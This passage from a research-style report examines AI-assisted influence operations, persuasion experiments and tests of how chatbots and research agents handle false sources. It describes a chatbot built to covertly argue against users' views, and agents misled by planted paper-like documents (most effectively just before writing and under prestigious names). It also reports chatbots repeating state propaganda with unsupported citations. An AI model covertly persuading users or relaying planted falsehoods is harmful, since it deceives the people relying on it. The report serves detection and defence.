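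These successes came from a short recording and an official-looking email, and none depended much on the appearance of research. The centre's articles seem to have been largely genuine. The centre may have given the operators contacts and a respectable cover, but the published accounts don't show that its articles persuaded anyone of anything about Ukraine. OpenAI also warns that the group took credit for events it had no part in, so the group's own reports of success are unreliable.

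### Invented columnists in real outlets

The Iranian operation that OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines" gained credibility by getting editors to publish its articles. A small Florida newspaper ran an opinion column about the consequences of war with Iran under the name Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the operation's seven invented authors. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, found similar pieces under the same name on the American site Daily Kos and in the British-based Middle East Monitor. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), most of the invented authors' biographies placed them in the United States, and the operators made social media accounts for them.

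The operators instructed ChatGPT mainly in Persian, using it to revise long English articles and write emails pitching them to editors. Revising an article is a much smaller task than planning and researching one, and the published accounts do not establish who wrote the first drafts. Darren Linvill, a researcher of influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the group write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

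OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, in roughly a dozen outlets. That total includes republished pieces, so there were probably fewer separate articles. The Daily Kos pieces appeared in a community section where staff do not review posts before publication, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

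The Iranian group's articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. Hanover published more in two days than the group did in most of a year. Exposure did not immediately stop the Iranian group either. One of its names, Michael Harrison, attracted attention in March 2026, when Meta shut down an Iranian campaign, but articles kept appearing for another seven months.

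### How far the operations spread

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a message has travelled beyond the accounts that first posted it. The investigator Ben Nimmo published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The table simplifies the definition of each category and includes examples that OpenAI rated.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
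|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its first audience. | Posts on X claiming that somebody had compromised ChatGPT users' data |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms, but few real people pick it up. | The social media comments of Bogus Bylines |
| 3 | It appears on several platforms and reaches some real audiences. | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | It spreads from social media into the mainstream press or other media. | The articles of Bogus Bylines |
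| 5 | Prominent people repeat or amplify it. | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or another concrete action, or to a call for violence. | None of the operations described here |

The categories measure spread, so a high category does not mean that an operation changed many minds. For example, one outlet that ran articles from Bogus Bylines had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. A follower count is also a poor measure of how many people read a particular column.

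Posts promoting the Burke Institute typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. Those channels also covered other political subjects and only sometimes mentioned the institute, so their followers were not necessarily an audience for its research. OpenAI considered what the operation had built more significant than its reach. DiResta's warning that unsuccessful networks can gain credibility over time applies here, since a website with an archive of real papers may look more convincing as it gets older.

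Bogus Bylines used the same tools for its articles and its comments, but the articles spread much further. Similarly, among the 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reports. OpenAI gave a Category 4 rating to an earlier operation from China that planted long articles in Latin American media, perhaps by paying for some of them. The outlet seems to have mattered more than the amount of text, although groups that can get into newspapers may also be more skilled in other ways.

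### A propaganda site before and after AI

The operations exposed in 2026 do not show how well the same people would have done without AI, but a study of an older case comes closer. In *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site at first mostly copied articles from elsewhere, then in 2023 began using a language model to rewrite them. The researchers compared its output before and after the change.

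After adopting AI, the website published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These results agree with what Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found when they compared the 2023 forecast with real operations.

This is stronger evidence than a single exposed operation, because the website serves as its own comparison. Still, the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as their budget or choice of stories. The articles were also rewritten news items rather than reports with citations. A model can rewrite a news item from one instruction, so the study provides evidence about writing with little effort but almost none about planning.

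### What the cases imply about planning layers

None of the published accounts of these operations documents the use of a program-like plan. The Hanover case comes closest. Its uniform headlines, stock phrases and 454 citations of a single study are consistent with a fixed plan run on one question after another with a shared store of evidence. They are also consistent with writers who had a strict house style and a common reading list, or with a person who pasted the same long instruction into a chatbot 124 times. Only the software, the working files or someone who took part could show which happened.

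OpenAI found that another operation, whose accounts posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, had asked ChatGPT for code to help automate its workflow. But the operation produced social media content, and automatic posting does not require the searching, outlining and citing that a planning layer organises.

The copying at the Burke Institute weakens the view that planning makes mass deception easier, since that view depends on good sourcing having been hard to obtain. The operators obtained it by copying papers, which were probably better scholarship than a language model would have written for them. But a copied paper argues only what its original author wanted to argue, so the operators had to write their own reports when they needed something that favoured Russia, and those reports were polemical. A planning layer could in principle have given them a scholarly text that argued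 their chosen case with real citations. Copying also left proof, because OpenAI could compare the copies with the originals.

Dark Clark shows that a well-organised group still chose to pay people in 2026, when language models could already write research reports cheaply. Local staff can attend events, make contacts and answer questions in person, none of which a report generator does. Staff could also become suspicious of their employer, although the centre's researchers apparently did not know who employed them. A group that wanted only text and feared exposure by its own staff would have more reason than this one to use a planning layer.

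The money spent on Hanover supports the sceptics. If each of the 124 reports had cost about $2 to generate, like VeriTrace's most expensive ones, they would have cost less than $250 in total. The two invoices came to $1 million. The invoices also covered audience research, scripts and distribution planning, and nobody outside the companies knows what share went on writing. But if AI wrote the reports, a cheaper way of writing them would hardly have changed the budget.

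These cases are a poor sample of what deceivers do. OpenAI found three of the four because the operators used its product, and Hanover left a public trail because Piro registered it. A covert group that ran a planning layer on its own computers would have left neither kind of evidence.

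## Whether sourced text changes the minds of people and the answers of chatbots

The published accounts of the fake institutes and journalists exposed in 2026 do not measure whether readers' beliefs changed. Researchers have measured such changes in experiments, but most of these tested chatbots that argue with people, and few tested texts that people simply read. AI systems can also read a misleading report and repeat its claims. Experiments on these systems use material that looks more like a planned report than the material used in experiments on people.

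### Why a mass of claims persuades

Factual claims seem to persuade people better than rhetorical technique does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on a political issue, using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

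The most persuasive strategy was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average.

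When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. One model that was told to use fabricated information became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Errors may become more common when a model has to produce many claims quickly. A planning layer with a store of real quotations might avoid these errors, and a deceiver could then persuade people with selective evidence at least as well as with fabrications. The experiments did not test this.

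*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The gap narrowed when the debaters studied the AI's methods and tried again, but it closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length. These limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

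The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the 13 groups in the analysis, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

Persuasion also changed how much people gave to charity. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

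When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A deceiver who wants to sway next week's council vote does not need a lasting effect, but one who wants to change public opinion would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly.

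### From conversations to reports

In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points in each case. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Text that can't respond to its reader therefore keeps much of the effect, at least when people are paid to read it.

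A twenty-page report is much longer than 200 words, however. It can contain far more claims than any of the conversations, but each added claim can't keep moving opinion by 0.3 points, since 200 claims would then move it by 60 points. Readers may also skip most of the pages. The experiments measured the effect of the number of claims and did not vary the citations attached to them. Earlier experiments on citations measured people's trust in an answer, which is easier to change than a political opinion. The large gains in *The Facade of Truth* were measured in language models, not people.

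The AI's advantage over human experts probably applies least to written reports. It depended on speed, and someone writing a report can spend a week gathering as many claims as a model produces in a minute. For reports, the main advantage of AI should be lower cost. This fits the earlier finding that a Russia-linked website published more after it adopted AI but was about as persuasive as before.

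### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 US voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

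The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.49. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1, a shift too small to distinguish from no effect.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across any mention of basic income, although the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group never saw the argument. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert mentions were short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The covert group also rated the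 chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

The result is less reassuring about research systems than about everyday chat, because somebody who asks for a report on basic income has already chosen the subject and will receive pages about it instead of 54 words. Velez and colleagues suggest that biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested. But few people ask about such subjects. They cite a count by Anthropic in which elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms.

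### Accurate stories that mislead millions

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much stories about COVID-19 vaccines influenced readers, using experiments with 18,725 people. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links shared on Facebook, then accounted for how many people had seen each link.

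Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but relatively few people saw them. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines reached far more people, and many came from mainstream news outlets. According to ScienceAlert, stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on the platform. The unflagged stories had an estimated total effect on people's willingness to be vaccinated about 46 times that of the flagged ones.

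The same thing could happen on a small scale in Aldermere, the invented town with free buses. Suppose a fringe website publishes an invented study and convinces 10% of its 200 readers that free buses cut traffic. The local newspaper prints only the accurate figure for Station Road, which convinces 2% of its 20,000 readers of the same thing. The accurate figure has then misled 400 people, compared with 20 for the invented study.

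A story about a death after vaccination can be correct in every detail and still mislead people who don't learn how rare such deaths are. The estimate therefore supports the view that selective evidence can do more harm than fabrication. It also supports the sceptics, because most of the difference was due to the stories' reach, which came from the outlets that published them. A planning layer could help a deceiver find accurate but one-sided material, but it can't give that material a newspaper's audience.

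The figure of 46 comes from a model that combines experimental effects with Facebook views, and nobody observed people skipping vaccinations. The journalists were presumably not trying to deceive anyone, and the study did not involve language models.

### When research agents read false documents

Chatbots and research systems could give a deceiver some of a newspaper's reach. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested how easily false documents mislead such systems. Its test framework, MisKnow-Agent, started from 100 research questions and gave each one a false conclusion. One was that a chemistry program had gained a feature that doesn't exist, and that 92% of research groups in the field already used it. A language model then wrote documents supporting these conclusions, and 5,933 of these documents passed the quality checks. The researchers kept them off the public web and added them only to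 the test systems' search results.

The experiment used two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it. Without the false documents, no report reached the false conclusions. With one false document available, 54.7% of reports did. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

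The point at which the documents entered the research mattered much more than their number.

| When the false documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| After the last search, just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

When a system receives a false document early, it still has many searches to run, and their results may displace the document. WebThinker splits the question into smaller parts and condenses what it reads, which may explain why it did better when the documents arrived early. That advantage disappeared when they arrived just before writing, so WebThinker had probably lost the early documents along the way rather than identified them as false. The middle row of the table is harder to compare with the others, because in that condition the documents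 appeared only if they matched one of the system's searches.

A document's position in the search results hardly mattered, but its appearance did. The same false conclusion misled 61.0% of reports when presented as a research paper and 37.5% when presented as a social media post. Documents attributed to prestigious institutions misled 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for those attributed to obscure ones. This gap was much wider in a separate test of Google's Gemini Deep Research, where the rates were 54% and 8%. These systems evidently treat the look of research as a sign of reliability, and a false institute such as Hanover can give its documents that look.

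The models could identify a false document when checking it was their whole task, but they often accepted it as one of many sources in a long investigation. Before the experiment, five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classed as misleading. The five included all three models that ran the research systems.

Reminding the system to verify its evidence, or having an agent check the finished report, helped to varying degrees. Without either defence, DeerFlow was misled in 60% to 76% of its reports, depending on the model. With both, the range was 15% to 62%. For the weakest model, the two together did slightly worse than either alone, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same contaminated collection.

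These rates are probably higher than a deceiver could expect on the open web, because the researchers wrote each document for a particular question and made sure that the system could find it. Some of the false conclusions were also about things that don't exist, such as an invented software feature, so few web pages would contradict them. A deceiver may not need to build a website, though. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) that research agents often rely on a few publicly editable pages, and that edits to these pages can sway the agents' reports.

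### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

Researchers have also tested chatbots on falsehoods that are already online, with results ranging from 5% to 71%. Much of this work concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on claims the network had spread. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), written by a NewsGuard employee, reports that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. NewsGuard's later tests covered false claims in the news more generally. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rate of 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026 the rate was more than 28%.

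Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

At the other extreme, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers. The brief covers 128 answers from each model.

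**The choice of questions** explains part of the gap. GDI deliberately built its questions from data voids. One was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media said it had, and mainstream outlets had not covered the claim, which was false according to the brief. Alyukov and colleagues used five questions from NewsGuard's report, five about obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three about claims that major news outlets had debunked. None of the 34 citations of Pravda sites appeared in answers to those last three.

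The mix of questions in a test can change the result even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 40% of its answers about data voids and 2% of those about well-covered subjects. A test with only data-void questions would give a rate of 40%. If only one question in ten concerned a data void, the rate would be 5.8%.

The **wording** of a question also matters. Unlike a neutral question, a leading question assumes that something happened. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had banned the social network Truth Social, which he had not done. Six answered as if he had, Nukta reported.

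GDI's results depend most on how it scored the answers. It counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer warned the reader. When asked about Volnoye, for example, Claude reported the Russian claim but added that it had found no independent confirmation. Of Claude's answers that repeated a claim, 28% presented it as true, which is about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

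Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's March 2025 report has a similar problem because it mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions. According to a summary of *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), NewsGuard's "failure rate" in a separate test in seven languages included responses that gave no information, which may be unhelpful but don't spread falsehoods.

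NPR and NewsGuard were more open about their method in a joint experiment in July 2026. They took 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Six chatbots corrected the falsehood in about three-quarters of their answers. All other answers, including muddled ones, counted as failures. In one of these, Meta's chatbot attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

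| Test | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims spread by the Pravda network | Repeating the claim, perhaps including some answers that flagged it | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of obscure and widely debunked claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | State falsehoods, half of the questions neutral and half leading | Anything short of a clear correction | About 25% |
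| GDI | Claims from data voids | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| GDI, same answers | Claims from data voids | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |

The choice of questions probably can't explain the whole difference between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard's five questions produced 160 of the 416 answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood had come from those questions, the rate for them would have been only 13%. Scoring must account for some of the rest, along with differences between the chatbots and between these five questions and the others NewsGuard asked.

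Chatbot answers also vary by chance. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, it presented the capture as fact in some answers and reported finding no evidence for it in others. Companies object that some tests don't use their finished products. After the British think tank Demos published a study of chatbots and Russian propaganda in July 2026, Mistral told Euronews (2026) that the researchers had used a raw model, which lacks some features of the company's ready-made assistant.

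None of these rates measures how often ordinary users come across a falsehood. Google called the questions in NPR's experiment rare and unrepresentative. Alyukov and colleagues think users come across falsehoods only when they ask a very specific question, reliable sources have barely covered the subject, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. They want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help establish how often this happens.

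In NPR's experiment, chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above the search results did worse than the results. A person who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be less likely to be misled, though someone who reads only the summary may not be.

### Planted pages and missing ones

The two sides also disagree about the cause. Sadeghi describes a deliberate effort, often called LLM grooming, in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will absorb them. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi quotes the pro-Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan, who told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

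Alyukov and colleagues think that missing information explains the results better. Pravda sites appeared in answers only where there was little else to cite, whereas they should have appeared on all sorts of subjects if the flood of articles had worked. The network also translates pro-Kremlin material regardless of whether other outlets have covered it, which is an inefficient way to target data voids. However, the conclusion rests on only thirteen questions, and the researchers cannot rule out that some campaigns do target data voids.

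The explanations are compatible. Sadeghi also reports that chatbots handle widely covered events well, such as the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, but do badly where coverage is thin. Coverage is thinner in some languages than in others. Sadeghi writes that tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

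A planned report on an obscure subject would combine the two causes, because its author would be filling a gap on purpose. The chatbot tests used claims that had spread mostly through news-like websites and social media, so they are only indirect evidence about reports with citations. The MisKnow-Agent results suggest that a document resembling a research paper might do better than a news article, but only once a system has found it.

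The remedy depends on the cause. If planted pages are the problem, AI companies could block the sites. GDI tried blocking a list of 191 sites with Claude. In 34 matched answers, the number with listed sites among their search results fell from 30 to 1, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before. In May 2025, NewsGuard similarly found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the claims, citing other unreliable sources instead. Filling the gap in reliable sources looks more promising. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who studies digital political persuasion, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they become part of its training data.

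## Detecting misleading reports by checking sources, claims and repeated patterns

Fact-checking articles can fill a gap only after someone has found the misleading reports in it. Checkers have several ways to find these reports, most of them suited to one kind of false support: invented sources, citations that don't support the claim, or selective evidence. AI-text detectors, the best-known tools, estimate only whether a language model wrote the text.

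### What AI-text detectors measure

Most detectors of generated text use one of two methods. Statistical detectors such as Binoculars measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Trained detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero learn the difference from large numbers of human and generated examples. Both work without help from the company behind the model, whereas watermark detection requires someone to have added a statistical signal to the text.

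Trained detectors now do much better than most statistical ones on standard tests. *MELD* (2026) compares detectors at settings that wrongly flag 1% of human texts. On generated texts that nobody had altered to hide their origin, Binoculars caught 70%, GPTZero 96% and Grammarly's detector more than 99%.

General-purpose models now detect AI-generated text about as well as these products. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave such models one text at a time, with a simple instruction and no web access. Across 24 collections of documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

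Texts that combine a person's ideas with a model's prose are harder to classify. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in a smaller test, recognised the prose as AI-written in 81% of these texts, compared with 97% of fully generated ones. A propagandist who supplied the argument and had a model write it up would produce this kind of mixed text.

Detectors also make more mistakes outside the standard collections. In a set of 1,000 news articles newer than any of the tested models, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram had classed as human. Some of those flags may be right, because nobody could confirm who wrote the articles. Detectors can also fail badly in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) reports that one freely available detector flagged 81% of human-written passages in Kazakh.

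Results also depend on what counts as AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a test on university application essays written before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

Even a perfect detector of model-written text would not show whether a text misleads. It would flag the local newspaper's honest report on school start times if a model had written it, but pass the scholarly papers that the Burke Institute copied and probably much of the work that Dark Clark's employees did in good faith. If 5% of generated reports and 5% of human-written ones were misleading, a flagged report would be just as likely to mislead as an unflagged one.

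### Why half of the flags can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when generated texts are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 reports are generated, and that a detector catches 95% of generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. It catches 95 of the 100 generated reports but also flags 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so 99 of its 194 flags (51%) are wrong.

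In general, let *b* be the share of texts that are generated (the base rate), *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table shows how the result changes for 10,000 texts when the detector always catches 95% of the generated ones.

| Generated texts | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
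|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 95 | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 50% | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

The best detectors belong in the top row on standard collections, but they might belong in one of the next two rows on new articles. Generated text probably makes up much more than 1% of many parts of the web, so a flag there is more reliable. A teacher or editor still needs more evidence than a flag to accuse someone.

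A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports results for an open version of Pangram and a version of Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when capable language models were not yet available. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of these pages, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example with 10,000 reports, requiring two such detectors to flag a report would cut the false alarms from 99 to about one and still catch about 90 of the 100 generated reports.

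For the expected overlap to be 5,422 pages, at least one of the detectors must have wrongly flagged more than 5% of the pages, a much higher rate than the best tools have on standard collections.

### Finding invented sources

The first test of a citation is whether the document exists. Rao and colleagues have built a free tool that looks up broken links in the Wayback Machine and sorts web addresses into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research system failed, but roughly two-thirds of those had once led to a real page.

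A missing archive copy makes invention likely but does not prove it, as *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also warns. In one test by Rao and colleagues, 10% to 20% of the addresses couldn't be classified automatically because the pages sat behind paywalls or blocked automated visitors. When the researchers tried a sample of 600 with browser software, 89% were live or merely blocked. A checker who counted every failed request as an invented source would therefore accuse many honest writers.

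The test is practical to run on every link, and both writers and checkers can use it. When Rao and colleagues gave their tool to three models that were answering questions with citations, the share of links that failed fell from between 5% and 16% to less than 1%. As such tools spread, working links will become weaker evidence about the quality of the rest of a report.

A document that exists can also be fake, like the papers the Burke Institute's operators tried to plant on academic platforms. The checker then has to look for the author, the author's employer and other work by the same person.

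### Checking whether a source supports the sentence

Once the link works, the checker must determine whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the sentence. Onweller and colleagues automated all three tests. Their software extracts every sentence with a citation and fetches the cited page, and a language model then judges relevance and factual support. The results for four of their 14 models show how much the last test matters.

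| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

As described above, support fell as models made more tool calls, and the fall began early. For GPT-5.4, support dropped from 79% at 2 calls to 46% at 10, more than half of its total decline. The share of relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a checker who checked only relevance would have missed the decline.

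Some of the failures may come from the test itself. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a writer who meant it to cover only the last sentence would score badly.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also catches citations attached to the wrong source. It uses two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. If a report contains seven citations and the cited source supports the statement in four of them, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. When a citation is wrong, the grids also show whether another source on the list supports the statement.

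The researchers asked nine search tools and deep research systems 303 questions in August 2025. Citation accuracy was mostly between 40% and 80%. The share of relevant statements not supported by any listed source ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Longer source lists did not guarantee better support. You.com's deep research system listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left about two-thirds of them uncited.

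These figures depend on a language model's judgments, because having people make some 80,000 comparisons would have cost too much. In a sample of 100, the model's verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human checkers (a correlation of 0.62). *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a more recent AI auditor that did better on an easier task, checking the citations in research papers. The researchers pointed some citations at the wrong paper, and the auditor caught all of them in three repetitions without flagging any of the others. Planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, and Wei and colleagues warn that false documents can mislead AI checkers too.

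Careful rules prevent some checking mistakes. *CompareDR* (2026), a test for deep research reports, tells its AI checker not to treat a page it cannot open as a contradiction, and to count a source that supports half of a sentence as partial support. The checker also has to judge the citation separately from the truth of the claim, because a true statement can cite a source that doesn't contain it. For legal reports, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) adds the question of whether a law applies to the case in hand, because a report can correctly describe a real law that doesn't apply.

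None of these failures proves an intention to deceive. The systems in these tests were answering ordinary questions, yet up to 61% of the citations from the leading commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' test failed. If honest and deceptive reports contain unsupported citations at the same rate, finding one in a report does not change the probability that the report is deceptive.

Whether a report's errors favour one side can be more informative than how many there are. Suppose a report on Aldermere's free buses has ten unsupported citations, all exaggerating the benefits. If the errors were independent and equally likely to favour either side, this would happen in about one in a thousand such reports (0.5¹⁰). The pattern would be good evidence of a slant, though an honest user can cause a slant by asking a leading question.

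### Looking for selective evidence

Selective evidence passes every citation check, so a checker has to compare the report with a fuller source, such as the whole cited document or other research on the subject.

Occasionally readers can detect an omission from the report itself. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* points out that anyone who adds up the two shares published in the German newspaper's article about the ARD poll will notice that some respondents are missing. A reader of the Aldermere report could likewise ask why it names only two roads.

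Software can check for such signs only roughly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for and one against. The deep research systems they tested gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of leading questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, so one-sidedness is common in honest use. A twenty-page report can also pass this test by including one weak objection. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a rule that compares all the evidence for a claim in pairs and flags mismatches as possible cherry-picking. The rule should work poorly when all the selected evidence agrees.

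**Comparing the report with its source** is more reliable, but language models find it hard to notice what is missing. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that check a doctor's notes against a transcript of the consultation. The researchers made pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single flaw. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would have given 50%.

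Rewording the instructions did not stop the model from missing omissions. Having it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, which turns a search for gaps into a series of simple checks. One version caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%, so both still missed most of the incomplete notes. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may still be better at finding them.

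The same procedure would work on the Aldermere report. The checker would list the main findings of the council's evaluation, including the town's total traffic, the count for each road, the bus journeys and the passenger survey, and look for each one in the report. The total, the counts for four of the roads and the survey would be missing. The checker would still have to judge which omissions change the conclusion, because every summary leaves something out.

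*What's Left Unsaid* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement on news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media. A model compared the impression a preview gives with the full article. The most accurate model not trained for the task caught 76% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering caught no more and wrongly flagged 19%, apparently because it treated harmless omissions as deceptive. The researchers kept only previews on which two other models agreed, so real cases would probably be harder.

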